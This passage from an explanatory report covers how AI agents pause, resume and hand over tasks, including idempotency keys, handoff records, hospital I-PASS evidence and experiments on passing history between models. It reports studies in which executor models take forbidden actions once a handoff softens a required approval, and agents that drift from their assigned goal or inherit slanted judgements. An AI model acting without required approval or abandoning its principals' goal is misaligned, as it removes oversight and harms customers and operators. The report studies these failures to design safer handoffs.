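Software could compute the key from the content of the request, but then a deliberate repeat would get the same key as an accidental one. In Trofimov and Novikov's data, such keys would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 recoveries. In 30 cases, they would also have matched changes that the task required, such as adding a product again after emptying the cart. It seems better for the software around the agent to assign a key when it first records the intended action, then pass that key to the receiver. Continuum's *Idempotency*, the documentation of another workflow engine, ties the key to the outside operation, so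 a new run produces the same key. The key still has to be specific enough to tell separate operations apart, because "refund-order-1182" would block a second, legitimate refund for the shipping fee.

### Undoing what has already happened

Returning to a checkpoint does not undo side effects. The remedy for an unwanted side effect is a compensating action that offsets it, such as sending a correction after a wrong email or charging a customer again after a mistaken refund. The customer still sees both the refund and the new charge on their statement, and Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it.

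Whoever compensates for earlier actions has to know which ones took effect. If the refund never went out, charging the customer $60 to reverse it creates a new error. In three of the harmful recoveries that Trofimov and Novikov found, the agent emptied a shopping cart that existed before the run, removing products the user had put there.

A crash can interrupt a reversal too. The workflow engine bunqueue resumes unfinished reversals and uses a local claim to prevent two from overlapping. Its documentation still requires idempotency at the provider, because the claim does not work across processes and may be lost in a crash.

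### Two workers at once

That claim is a simple lock, a record that lets only one worker at a time act on a task. Locks usually expire, since a crashed worker would otherwise block the task forever. But a worker that seems to have crashed may only be slow. The shop's agent could hang for ten minutes, lose the lock to a human colleague, then resume and send the refund it was about to issue.

One way to stop a previous holder from acting after a handover is to give each new holder of the task a higher number. If a colleague has taken over with number 8 and the agent still has number 7, the system that carries out refunds rejects any request numbered below 8. An outside payment provider won't check a shop's internal numbers, so the shop would have to send every refund through its own program that checks them. Khan built a related program that every outside action has to pass through. After a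 run is cancelled, the program rejects further actions from that run, but it can't stop an action that bypasses it.

### When someone presses stop

Feng and colleagues ask whether a system should abort, finish or roll back an action that is interrupted. The answer depends on how far the action has progressed and what it affects. An agent that is reading or calculating can abort at once. One that is halfway through editing files should either finish the edit or restore the last checkpoint, so that no file is left half-written. If an agent has already sent a refund request, aborting only stops it from waiting for the reply. The safer course is to wait, save the result and then reverse the refund if the user no longer wants it. An agent sending 500 emails can stop between two of them and record how many it has sent.

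LangGraph's graceful shutdown follows the second option. It lets the running step finish, including any retries, then saves a checkpoint from which the run can resume. Finishing the step can take a while, so LangChain recommends adding a timeout where a hard limit is necessary.

A framework can report that a run has stopped when it hasn't. Khan cancelled runs in five Python frameworks while a tool was working in a separate thread. In all five, the caller saw the cancellation, but the action still took effect afterwards. The same thing happened in Temporal when an action never checked in with the service, but an action that checked in regularly received the cancellation and stopped cleanly. An interface should therefore show "stopping" until the outcome of the last action is known. Otherwise a colleague could take over an order that shows no refund, issue one, and see the agent's refund appear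 a few seconds later.

### What goes stale during a pause

A saved state can go out of date within seconds because the world keeps changing during a pause. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) cite an average gap of 6.5 seconds between observation and action on OSWorld, a set of tasks for agents that operate a computer. Their system monitors the screen during this gap and discards a planned action if its target has disappeared. Together with better timing of the agent's observations, this raised the success rate on changing websites from 39.5% to 44.2%.

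Waiting for a person takes longer. Suppose the shop's agent asks for approval on Friday and the manager answers on Tuesday. A colleague may have edited the order record in the meantime, so before writing to the record, the receiver should compare its current version with the one in the checkpoint. Otherwise the receiver may overwrite the colleague's changes. The replacement may have risen from $60 to $75 or gone out of stock. The sender's login may have expired, though the receiver should be using their own anyway.

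Permissions can also change. Holloran (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals*, recommends checking them both when someone approves an action and when it runs, because roles may change while the task sits in a queue. The manager's approval of a $60 replacement does not cover a $75 one. In Xu's tests, software that rejected invalid or outdated authority before acting blocked all 100 unauthorised actions that a version without the check let through, with no measurable loss of speed.

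### A pause built into the protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. Its July 2026 version changed how a tool gets an answer from a person partway through a call. Before that, the server running the tool commonly kept a connection open and held the unfinished work in memory. Caldeira (2026) explains in *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* that this was fragile because the answer had to reach the same server process, and a routine restart could destroy the paused work.

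Under the new rules in Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, the server ends its response with "input required", a list of questions and a block of saved state. The agent's software collects the answers and resends the original request with the answers and the unchanged state. A different server process can continue because the request contains everything it needs. Caldeira's demonstration ran only one server, so it did not test whether another could continue the work.

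The saved state passes through the agent's side, so the server has to treat it as possibly altered by an attacker. The specification recommends including the user's identity, a short expiry time and an identifier for the original request, and checking all three when the state comes back. Caldeira's version signs the state and lets it expire after five minutes. If the state has expired or does not match the request, the server denies the action. Five minutes would be too short for the shop's manager, who would have to be asked again on Tuesday with current details.

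Resuming is a retry, so it again risks duplicates. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes guidance from the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". The specification also warns that its recommended checks do not ensure that a saved state works only once. If the manager's approval arrives twice before it expires, both copies pass, so the server needs its own record of used approvals, or a key on the replacement order, to avoid sending two parcels.

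## Writing the handoff record

A well-chosen stopping point lets somebody resume the work, but the receiver still has to find out what state it is in, and much of that information has to come from the handoff record.

### A bad record and a better one

Suppose the shop's agent has to give up its case on a Friday afternoon and leaves this note:

> The parcel had the wrong address, so I cancelled it and refunded the customer. The replacement just needs the manager's OK. Please finish this today, as she has been waiting all week.

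Nothing in the note is exactly false, but a colleague who reads "refunded" will assume the money has arrived, and the agent never received confirmation. "Just needs the manager's OK" makes the approval sound like a formality, and the last sentence gives the colleague a reason to order the replacement without it. The colleague may also spend a quarter of an hour repeating the agent's attempt to correct the address on the first parcel.

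A better record takes about a minute longer to read:

| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Goal | The customer has her lamp at the right address by next Friday. |
| Constraints | Refund no more than $60 in total. |
| Decisions and reasons | Refunded at once because the shop could not yet promise a replacement. Proposed a free replacement because the wrong address was the shop's mistake. |
| Tried without success | Changing the address on the first parcel. The carrier refuses changes once a label exists. |
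| Verified | Shipment cancelled at 14:02. The carrier's site confirms it. |
| Not verified | Refund of $60, sent at 14:05 with the key "refund-order-1182". No confirmation yet. |
| Pending | Request for approval, sent to the manager at 14:10. No answer yet. |
| Blocker | Do not order or promise the replacement until the manager approves it. |
| Who may decide | The duty manager, nobody else. |
| Allowed meanwhile | Remind the manager, check the stock, tell the customer that the shop is still deciding. |
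| If things change | If the lamp no longer costs $60 or is out of stock, ask the manager again. |
| Next step | Look up the refund with the payment provider. If it is missing, resend it with the same key. |

Some of these entries hold information that exists nowhere else. A failed attempt usually leaves no trace in the workspace, and the order record looks the same whether or not the agent contacted the carrier. The reasons for decisions are also lost if no one writes them down, and the receiver needs them when circumstances change. If the customer writes that she has bought a lamp elsewhere, a colleague who knows only that a replacement is pending will probably keep chasing the approval. If the record also includes the reason for the replacement, which was to apologize, the colleague can offer her something different.

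The record also separates what the agent has checked from what it only believes, so that whoever takes over knows to check the refund but not the cancellation. In a programming task, the most useful verified fact may be that the fix already works, as it often did when KC and Budathoki interrupted their first agent.

The next step is a single action, so the colleague can begin without planning the whole case. If that action proves impossible, they can use the goal and the constraints to choose another.

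Software can copy the times, amounts and keys from its log, which is safer than asking a model to recall them. The sender has to supply the reasons and the failed attempts. A model taking over the task could read the whole trajectory instead, and sometimes does better if it does, but few people have time to read it all.

### When a condition stops binding

Careless wording does the most damage in the blocker entry. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, the study of missing approvals and similar conditions, traced how this happens in office requests, such as sharing a restricted document or exporting customer data. Each episode has three stages. A reviewer that can see the full policy finds the blocker. A second model call then writes the handoff, and a third, the executor, reads the handoff and chooses an action from a list without seeing the policy. The reviewer had correctly found the blocker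 in all 1,296 episodes of the main experiment, so a failure to notice it cannot explain the later errors.

The researchers describe a blocker with four fields:

- The stop status says that a certain action is off limits for now. In the shop, nobody may order the replacement.
- The prerequisite is the condition that would lift the restriction, here an approval.
- The responsible authority is whoever can meet that condition, here the duty manager.
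- The permitted alternative, or fallback, is what the receiver may do in the meantime, such as reminding the manager.

A handoff can mention a condition without preserving the restriction it imposes. In one example, the reviewer notes that a summary for a vendor must not leave the company without a security review. The handoff calls the approval a formality that someone can complete afterwards. The executor acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway. The researchers distinguish semantic availability, meaning the information is still in the text, from operational preservation, meaning it still limits what the receiver does. A fact-checker comparing the handoff with its source might find every topic present and pass it.

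To produce such handoffs, the researchers had models write under different kinds of pressure. They counted a blocker as "deactivated" if the text turned it into a caveat, postponed it or dropped something the receiver needed in order to act on it:

| How the handoff treated the blocker | Blockers deactivated | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Carried it over directly | 0% | 0% |
| Left the approval for the receiver to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
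| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Worked it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Cited an earlier approval or exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Put a deadline ahead of it | 34.2% | 28.3% |
| Shortened the text but kept its structure | 27.8% | 0% |

Leaving the approval to the receiver, called ownership deferral, did the most harm. A sentence like "please make sure the approvals are in order" turns one named person's decision into a check that the receiver may or may not make, even though it sounds responsible. The amount of damage to the text did not predict harm very well. Repeated summarising deactivated 97.2% of blockers, yet led to forbidden actions about half as often as ownership deferral.

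### Repairing the record or warning the reader

The researchers then took 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, and tested each one both as it was and with all four fields inserted. They ran each version through the executor by two routes, for 128 runs per version. With the original handoffs, the executor recognised the blocker in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. With the fields inserted, it recognised the blocker in 99.2% and never chose a forbidden action.

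Of the four fields, the stop status mattered most. Leaving out any one of the other three still led to no forbidden actions, and recognition stayed above 90%. Leaving out the stop status lowered recognition to 40.6% and raised forbidden actions to 7.0%. In a related test with newly written handoffs, adding only the stop status reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the prerequisite reduced them to 73.4%. "Do not order the replacement until the manager approves it" is therefore a much better way to write a blocker than "Manager's approval missing." The other fields are still worth including, because a receiver who knows only that it must stop doesn't know whom to ask.

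Another option is to change the reader's instructions instead of the record. Telling the executor to check for visible authorisation before acting cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, and a stricter instruction cut them to zero. But 95.3% of the handoffs still contained a deactivated blocker, because the text itself hadn't changed. If the executor then passes the same text to a worker without that instruction, the risk could return. The experiment stopped at one executor, so this is an inference, but a modest one.

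An agent that handles payments should probably have both the check and a good handoff record. The check protects against bad records, and the receiver can use a good record to see what to do once the check has stopped it.

### How far to trust these numbers

The 60.8% figure depends heavily on the executor's instructions. The executor was instructed to treat the handoff as authoritative, stop for an explicit blocker and treat caveats as non-blocking. Once a handoff had turned the blocker into a caveat, taking a forbidden action was close to following instructions. A simple authorisation check produced a large improvement, which suggests that an executor with more cautious instructions would have done much less harm with the same handoff.

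The deactivation rates also come from handoffs that the researchers deliberately made worse, so they show how deferring a decision can affect a record, but not how often ordinary handoffs defer one. All the tasks were synthetic, with fixed permissions and a short list of possible actions.

The restored wording seems to have had an effect of its own. The full repair added the four fields but also replaced the handoff's recommended action with the permitted alternative, so the executor might simply have followed the new recommendation. But the version without the permitted alternative kept the original recommendation and also produced no forbidden actions.

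Models differed a great deal in how often they chose a forbidden action. Across all conditions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in its thinking mode did so in 58.3% of episodes, while GPT-5.4-mini never did, even though 22.7% of its handoffs had a deactivated blocker. The automatic scoring looks fairly sound. A panel of five models judged 240 handoffs without knowing how the researchers had produced or scored them. The panel's majority agreed with the automatic scoring 93% of the time on whether the blocker still worked, but only 65% of the time on whether the text named the right authority, so findings about that field are less reliable.

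### Shift changes in hospitals

Nobody has tested written handoffs between people more thoroughly than hospitals have. The best-known format is I-PASS, which doctors use when one shift gives its patients to the next. AHRQ's *Tool: I-PASS*, a guide from the American government's healthcare research agency, lists its five parts:

- Illness severity, which is "stable", "watcher" or "unstable".
- Patient summary, including the events so far and the treatment plan.
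- Action list, with a time and an owner for each item.
- Situation awareness and contingency planning, which covers what might happen and what to do about it.
- Synthesis by receiver, in which the incoming doctor sums up what they heard, asks questions and repeats the main tasks.

The shop's record has rough equivalents for most of this, but not for the last part, because the sender can't tell from a written note whether the reader understood it. An agent taking over could do something similar by restating the blocker and stating its planned first action before it acts, if the sender or a person is still there to correct it.

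Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) ran the main study, *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, on children's wards in nine hospitals. They measured errors for six months, introduced I-PASS over the next six, and then measured errors again for six months at the same time of year. Research nurses searched records and staff reports for possible errors. Two physicians who did not know which period an incident came from then decided whether it was an error and whether it had caused harm.

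Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable injuries fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. The spoken handover took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that something else changed on those wards during the year. This is less likely because injuries that better care could not have prevented stayed about the same, at 3.0 and then 2.8 per 100 admissions, and a general change in the patients or the counting might have moved these too. But the nurses who looked for errors knew which period they were in. Handovers improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. At one hospital, errors fell from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions, and without it the overall reduction would have been about 17%.

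Besides the format, the programme included a two-hour workshop, role-playing, senior doctors who watched handovers and gave feedback, and a publicity campaign with its own logo. Starmer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which elements mattered most. A company that copies the five headings into its agents' prompts reproduces only the easiest part of the programme.

A larger study, *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023), extended the programme to 32 hospitals, including wards for adults. The share of written handovers that usually or always included all five parts rose from 10% to 74%, and junior doctors reported 47% fewer cases of harm from bad handovers. This evidence is weaker than the first study's because the people counting the harm had taken the training themselves. As in the first study,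 there were no comparison hospitals. Several authors own shares in a company that sells I-PASS training, but they designed the study before the company existed, and statisticians with no ties to the company did the analysis.

Randomised trials are less encouraging. AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of the evidence up to 2024, includes two trials of I-PASS, and neither found a significant effect on patient outcomes. Some of these outcomes, such as length of stay, depend on so much besides handovers that the trials could easily have missed a real benefit. AHRQ rates the evidence that I-PASS reduces errors as moderate and notes that nearly all the favourable results come from the people who developed it.

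In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) also found that, eighteen months after the training, notes were still better on eight of nine measures but readmissions had not changed significantly. A fixed format with training clearly makes records more complete. It plausibly also prevents harm, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

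### Clinical notes written by AI

Language models now write some of these notes. A discharge summary is a kind of handoff, since it tells the patient's next doctors what the hospital did. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* describes a test from April 2025 at a Dutch teaching hospital. Eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which one in each pair a physician wrote and which one a model wrote.

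The model's and physicians' summaries were about equally correct. The model's were shorter but less complete, with a median completeness score of 4.5 out of 5 against 5.0 for the physicians'. Both reviewers trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%, and they rejected nine of the model's summaries (3.1%). Total scores were the same because the model's brevity made up for its omissions. It is strange to accept that trade in a handoff, because leaving out a drug matters more than including an extra paragraph.

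Even a low error rate per sentence can leave many notes with at least one error. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports a study by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes, which were not specifically handoff notes. Clinicians found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences and judged 44% of those inventions serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. The omission rate was higher, at 3.45%. If inventions occurred independently, a 20-sentence note would have about a 26% chance of containing at least one and a 12% chance of containing a serious one. They probably cluster in difficult cases, which would leave more notes without any.

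The most detailed figures on notes that pass a patient from the emergency department to a ward come from an older study, *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024). Hartman, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small model even then, on 1,500 cases from a New York hospital. Three emergency physicians rated the model's notes and physician-written notes for 50 other patients. The rate of incorrect content was 9.6% for the model and 2.0% for the physicians.

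The model rarely invented facts, and the physician raters considered none of its inventions dangerous. They worried more about omissions and faulty logic, such as a wrong connection between two true facts. In 8.7% of ratings, they thought an omission from the model's note could lead to an event one step below life-threatening, and in 7.3% they thought its faulty logic could. They gave no such ratings to the notes written by physicians. A current model would presumably make fewer mistakes, but later figures from Asgari and colleagues also show more omissions than inventions.

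Hartman and colleagues also scored the notes automatically by how closely their wording matched a reference text. On one of these measures the model scored 0.322 and the physicians 0.088, although the physicians who read the notes preferred the human ones on every quality they rated. The reference texts were edited notes of the kind the model had learned to imitate, so the measure favored the model. A team that judges its agents' handoff records by similarity to a template could likewise give higher scores to worse records.

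Human review is the usual safeguard. Bishop and colleagues cite a study in which emergency staff who reviewed AI-written handoff summaries found both omissions and mischaracterisations. Omissions are harder to catch because there is no doubtful sentence for a reader to question. A reviewer has to check the patient's chart, or in the shop's case the log, for what should be in the note. Fixed sections make this easier. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system for hospitals in Taiwan that uses a separate prompt to draft each section of the handover, so a nurse can compare one section at a time with the data behind it.

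## How much history to give a model that takes over

A model that takes over a task can get the sender's full history, a shorter record, or no history, only the files as they stand. Two large experiments from 2026 compared these options on programming tasks, and their results seem to conflict. In one, receivers did best with the full history. In the other, a strong model that took over from a weak one solved more tasks when it had no history.

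### Working from the files alone

KC and Budathoki measured what they call handoff debt, the extra work a receiver does to find out what the sender already knew. They took 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, leaving out the easiest, and had Qwen 3.6 27B start on each. They interrupted it at three points, which were after its first edit to the program, after the first test result that followed, and after its first edit in response to a failed test. Only 31 runs reached the last point, so there were 181 interruptions.

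At each interruption, the receiver got the same files with one of four records: no history, the full history, a free-form summary, or a structured note. The note had fixed fields for details such as the changed files, the latest test and any remaining doubts. The receivers were Qwen itself, Gemma 4 31B and Devstral Small 2 24B, with 2,172 runs in total. KC and Budathoki instructed all of them to treat the record as historical notes and to check it against the files.

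The table gives the median number of events, where an event is one action by the model or one result from a tool, and the share of tasks solved:

| Record | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 99 events, 46.4% | 49 events, 42.5% | 175 events, 34.3% |
| Full history | 41 events, 52.5% | 21 events, 49.2% | 73 events, 49.2% |
| Summary | 53 events, 51.4% | 33 events, 44.2% | 123 events, 43.6% |
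| Structured note | 55 events, 50.8% | 39 events, 43.6% | 125 events, 44.8% |

Giving the receiver any record of the earlier work cut the number of events by 20 to 59% and the number of tokens it read by 42 to 63%. The full history saved the most events. It made the first prompt about twelve times as long, but the receiver still read fewer tokens in total because it took fewer steps and so reread much less. Qwen read a median of 1.63 million tokens with no history, 811,000 with the full history, and 602,000 with summaries, not counting the tokens used to write the summaries. Records also reduced the number of events when KC and Budathoki repeated 40 of the handoffs three times, and when they had Gemma or Devstral start the tasks.

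The gains in tasks solved were smaller. The full history added 6 to 7 percentage points for Qwen and Gemma and 15 for Devstral. Summaries and structured notes clearly helped only Devstral, and the gains for the other two could be chance. With a summary, Devstral solved 17 more of the 181 cases, but 13 of those came from cases where the sender's repair already worked and Devstral only had to avoid breaking it. Where the work was unfinished, receivers completed 14 to 24% of the tasks without history and only 24 to 28% with the record that helped each of them most.

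Missing history did the most harm when the handoff came after a failed test. Working from the files alone, Qwen then needed a median of 122 events, compared with 101 after the first edit and 93 after the first test result. The files contain the latest edit but don't show that a test failed or that the edit was an attempt to fix the failure. With the full history, Qwen solved 15 of these 31 cases, compared with 11 from the files alone, and Devstral solved 12, compared with 6.

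No kind of record was best on every task. On one task from Sphinx, a documentation tool, only the receiver with the full history succeeded. On another, only the receiver with the structured note succeeded. That note named the bug, the relevant test and a doubt about the partial fix. On a task from the testing tool pytest, the structured note left it unclear whether the sender's tests had passed, and the receiver with that note failed. The receivers with a summary or the full history succeeded. Each receiver tried each task only once, so luck may have played a part.

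### Handing up and handing down

Ganz and colleagues compared similar options for models that differ much more in price and ability. They paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Each pair attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified in both directions, switching models at one of seven steps. The earliest was the step by which 5% of the starting model's solo runs on tasks of similar difficulty had ended, and the latest was the step by which half had. The comparisons cover only tasks that were still running at the switch. The receiver always kept the files. It got either the full history, a summary by the sender, a summary it wrote itself from the full history, or no history. The study totaled 58,000 runs, including single-model runs for comparison.

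Ganz and colleagues score each handoff on two scales. Let *R* be the share of tasks solved and *C* the mean cost of a task:

quality recovery = 100 × (*R* − *R*weak) / (*R*strong − *R*weak)

cost-savings retention = 100 × (*C*strong − *C*) / (*C*strong − *C*weak)

Quality recovery is 0 if the pair solves no more than the weak model alone and 100 if it matches the strong model. Cost-savings retention is 100 if the pair costs as little as the weak model and 0 if it costs as much as the strong one.

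When Haiku handed over to Opus with the full history, the pair solved 69.2% of tasks at $1.61 each. Haiku alone solved 60.7% at $0.40, and Opus alone solved 79.2% at $0.72. Quality recovery is therefore 8.5 / 18.5, or 46%. Cost-savings retention is −0.89 / 0.32, or −278%, which is negative because the pair cost more than Opus alone. The published figures are 47% and −285% because Ganz and colleagues calculated both measures at each switch point and then averaged them.

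Each cell below gives quality recovery first and cost-savings retention second:

| What the receiver got | Up, Claude | Up, GPT | Down, Claude | Down, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 47%, −285% | 36%, 26% | 50%, 80% | 79%, 14% |
| Summary by the sender | 60%, −11% | 40%, 49% | 56%, 78% | 72%, 10% |
| Summary by the receiver | 49%, −82% | 40%, 10% | 42%, 73% | 75%, 13% |
| No history | 64%, −30% | 84%, −8% | 28%, 59% | 53%, 10% |

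When a weaker model handed over to a stronger one, quality was highest with no history and lowest with the full history in both families. The gap was 12.2 percentage points of tasks solved for GPT but only 3.1 for Claude. For Claude, no history was also only slightly better than Haiku's summary, and the summary made the task six cents cheaper. When a stronger model handed over to a weaker one, no history gave the lowest quality in both families.

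For the Claude pair, restarting solved ten percentage points more of the tasks than continuing with the full history. It was also cheaper, at $0.90 a task including Haiku's abandoned work. Letting Haiku finish before starting Opus from scratch would still have cost only $1.12. The restart results were calculated from separate runs of the two models, so their quality is necessarily the same as that of Opus alone. With GPT, restarting solved more tasks but cost more. It solved 83.7% at $0.51 a task, while continuing solved 67.5% at $0.36, so each additional task solved cost about $0.93.

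Restarting also solved more tasks than keeping the files and dropping only the history, by 6.8 points for Claude and 4.0 for GPT. The weak model's unfinished edits therefore seem to do some harm even without the history. On longer tasks, though, restarting discards more work. In *SWE-Residual* (2026), a collection of unfinished work by earlier agents, the sender had changed a median of nine files on the DeepSWE tasks, and 88 of the 165 workspaces failed only one to three tests. Restarting could waste work that is this close to completion.

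### Why the two experiments disagree

KC and Budathoki tested three models of similar size, and Qwen, the sender, did best of the three when it had to work from the files alone. The receivers were therefore about as strong as the sender or slightly weaker, and the study did not test a much stronger model taking over from a weak one. The full history helped Devstral, the weakest receiver, the most, which agrees with what Ganz and colleagues found for handoffs to weaker models.

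The strong models that took over from weaker ones also had to rediscover things. When Sol took over from Luna without any history, the whole run averaged 25 steps, compared with 17 when Sol had the full history. But the pair solved 79.7% of tasks instead of 67.5%. Some of the rediscovery was apparently worth the extra steps, since a strong model that works out the problem afresh can reach a better answer than the one it would have inherited. A weak model gains less from starting afresh, because it may not be able to work out what the strong model already had.

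The effect of timing fits this explanation. With the full history, Opus recovered 57% of the quality gap when it took over early from Haiku, but 39% when it took over late, after Haiku had had more time to make mistakes. Haiku did better when it took over later from Opus, recovering 35% after early handoffs and 61% after late ones. For GPT, later handoffs to the stronger model also recovered less, but timing made little difference in handoffs to the weaker one.

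The instructions also differed. Ganz and colleagues passed on the full history without indicating that the model had changed, whereas KC and Budathoki told their receivers that another agent had done the earlier work. This difference probably explains little, because Opus's success rate rose only from 69.3% to 70.5% when Ganz and colleagues added a message that a different model had produced the history. However, the message included no instruction to check the earlier work, so a stronger warning might do more.

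### Where the extra cost comes from

A long history makes each of the receiver's steps more expensive. Each step by Opus cost 2.2 times as much with the full history as with a summary by the sender, and each step by Sol cost 1.6 times as much, while the number of steps stayed about the same. The increase was larger for the Claude pair because Haiku works in many small steps. At the middle switch point on a task of medium difficulty, Haiku had already taken 51 steps and Luna only 10, so Opus had far more to read than Sol. The Claude pair also has little room for savings, because Opus alone costs only about twice as much as Haiku per task.

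When a task was handed down without history, each step cost about the same, but Haiku took 1.6 times as many steps as it did with a summary, and Luna took twice as many. KC and Budathoki measured the same rediscovery.

The length of a history may also lower the quality of a model's work. In *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), agents solved 68% of SWE-bench tasks with their full history and 84% with only the recent part. They used 1.71 million tokens per task with the full history and 366,000 with the recent part.

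Whether a handoff saves money also depends on the task's difficulty. On easy tasks, handing up from Haiku to Opus wasted money no matter how much history Opus received. On the hardest tasks, when Opus received a summary or no history, the pair cost less than Opus alone and recovered 65 to 74% of the quality gap. There were only about 24 such tasks at each switch point, so Ganz and colleagues treat this as a lead to follow up.

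### When the facts arrive during the task

A SWE-bench task gives the agent the whole request at the start, but many real requests grow along the way, as when a customer adds a new wish with each message. Ganz and colleagues tested handoffs on 535 tasks whose requirements arrived one at a time, in 3 to 12 pieces, always passing on the full conversation. For Claude, upward handoffs now recovered 86% of the quality gap, compared with 31% for downward ones. Only the model working when the last piece arrives can solve the complete problem, so it helps if the strong model is working then. The GPT pair is a less clear test because Luna and Sol were within six points of each other on three of the five kinds of task.

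The result was different again on 200 web research questions that require a lot of searching, where Sol took over from Luna with the full history and recovered 96% of the quality gap. A weak model's web findings may be safer to inherit than its edits to a program, since a relevant page is just as useful to the next model, whereas a bad edit has to be found and undone. But the inherited searches saved Sol only about 3 of 33 steps, and restarting would still have been cheaper. Handing down from Sol to Luna recovered 57% of the gap and kept 77% of the savings.

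Ganz and colleagues did not test summarizing or leaving out the history on either kind of task, so it is unclear whether a strong model would do even better on these tasks without the weak model's history.

### Habits and mistakes in the history

Besides facts, a history shows how the sender phrased things, what it checked and which ideas it kept returning to. The receiver may carry on in the same way.

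Switching models for just one reply can affect performance. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had each of nine models write the last reply in conversations begun by each of the others. Compared with conversations the last model had written alone, scores on a test of following accumulated instructions changed by between −8 percentage points, when Claude Haiku 4.5 took over from GPT-5-nano, and +13, when GPT-5-nano took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of the gain reflects the first model's work, since the score also depends on how well the earlier replies followed the instructions.

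The effect was weaker on questions about a text, but it did not disappear, even though the receiver still had the text in front of it. Some models stuck to the earlier answers instead of going back to the source. Khraishi and colleagues could explain 70 to 74% of the variation between pairs by adding one number for the sender and one for the receiver:

change ≈ average + influence of the sender + sensitivity of the receiver

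So a company could estimate many pairs without testing each one, but it would have to repeat the process for each kind of task, because a receiver's sensitivity on one of the two tests did little to predict its sensitivity on the other.

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, studied what a model picks up from the history it inherits. They used series of related tasks, such as a set of purchases that have to work together, and switched models between two of the tasks. In one example, a small Qwen model normally typed short product searches and bought the wrong item. After inheriting a larger Qwen model's history, it typed more detailed searches and bought the right one. The larger model mentioned its budget and its checks less often after inheriting the small model's history. Strong models did worse after inheriting weaker models' histories even when the researchers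 compared only runs with the same earlier successes and failures, so inherited failures cannot be the whole explanation.

Choi and colleagues found the same reversal as Ganz and colleagues. When the larger Qwen model took over from the small one, it completed 29.9% of the remaining tasks with a summary and 23.7% with the full history. When the small model took over from the larger one, it completed 14.7% with a summary and 28.6% with the full history. Both kinds of record passed on information, but the summaries removed most of the sender's habits, which helped the larger model and hurt the small one. In all 16 comparisons where control passed back and forth several times, summarising only the weaker model's work before each switch to the stronger model worked better than passing on the full history.

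Many strong models can't ignore bad reasoning. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025), Li and Goyal interrupted 15 open-weight models on problems they could solve and inserted reasoning about a different problem. AM-Thinking-32B, the best at mathematics with an average score of 82.6%, got back to the right answer only 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B, with an average of 59.9%, did so 98.4% of the time. A model's benchmark score is evidently a poor guide to how well it recovers. The exact rates probably don't carry over to real handoffs, because a passage about another problem is much cruder than a weak model's plausible mistake.

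Good reasoning did not always help either. Li and Goyal gave models the opening part of a stronger model's correct solution to math problems that the models almost never solved alone. No model solved more than 9.2% of the problems that were too hard for all the models tested. Handing a task to a weaker model may therefore work only if the stronger model has already done the part that the weaker one can't do.

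### Inherited goals and judgements

A model that takes over a task can also inherit the previous model's drift from the goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues told agents to manage a fund for profit while messages in the simulation pressed them to favour low-emission companies. The newer models kept to the goal for 30 steps when they worked alone. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted under the pressure, and so did several newer models when they took over from it. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly drifted further from the goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

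In another version, the agents had to switch from cutting emissions to making a profit partway through. Most of the models that took over recognised the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but they didn't sell the low-emission shares they had inherited. The portfolio, which is the workspace in this task, still reflected the old goal, so removing the conversation might not have been enough. GPT-5-mini returned fully to the goal only when it was told explicitly that the goal applied to existing holdings as well as new money.

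A model's judgement influences later models mainly through the reasons given for it. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) had models judge in turn whether voters should recall certain Taiwanese officials. Only the first model saw ten social media comments, most of them in favour of recall. On a scale from −1 to 1, the later models shifted by 0.097 on average when they received its verdict and reasons, but by only 0.021 when they received just its verdict and a confidence rating.

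The slant would have been hard to spot, because fewer than 5% of the exposed model's explanations repeated a claim from the comments. Changing models gave some protection, since a receiver repeated the previous verdict 76% of the time if the same model had written it and 53% of the time if a different one had. Every model in the chain also had the official evidence, so it could form its own view, which a receiver with only the sender's account can't do.

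### Copied cheating

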